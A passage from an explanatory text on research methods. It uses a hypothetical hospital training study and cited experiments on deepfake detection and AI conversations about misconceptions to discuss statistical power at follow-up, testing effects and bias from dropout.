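A hospital that recruited only 78 people per group would have about 55 left in each after three months. Its chance of detecting the remaining effect would be roughly one in five, so it would probably report that the benefit had disappeared when half of it was still there. The two-week deepfake test may have missed a remaining effect in the same way. The five-point gap is about 0.22 SD if people's scores varied as much as they had the first time, and detecting that takes over 320 people per group. Geissler and colleagues had about 130,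 so their result doesn't show whether the effect had disappeared or only shrunk.

The first test can also distort the second. If quizzes strengthen memory, nurses who take a test straight after the practice will remember more three months later than nurses in an ordinary hospital would. Maertens and colleagues avoided this with their text by testing different people at each delay. The hospital could do the same, but would then need another 78 nurses per group for the immediate test.

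Dropout can also bias the results, as well as shrink the sample. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a study of AI conversations about common misconceptions, 20% of the people who had discussed a neutral subject were missing after two months, compared with 8% of those who had read a textbook. The people who left had started with beliefs about as strong as those who stayed, which is reassuring, but their beliefs may still have changed differently afterwards. In their original analysis, Costello and colleagues used a stricter check, assuming that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their starting belief. The AI conversation still lowered belief by 12.7 points out of 100. For the nurses, the equivalent assumption is that everyone who left the practice group catches no more errors than before the course.
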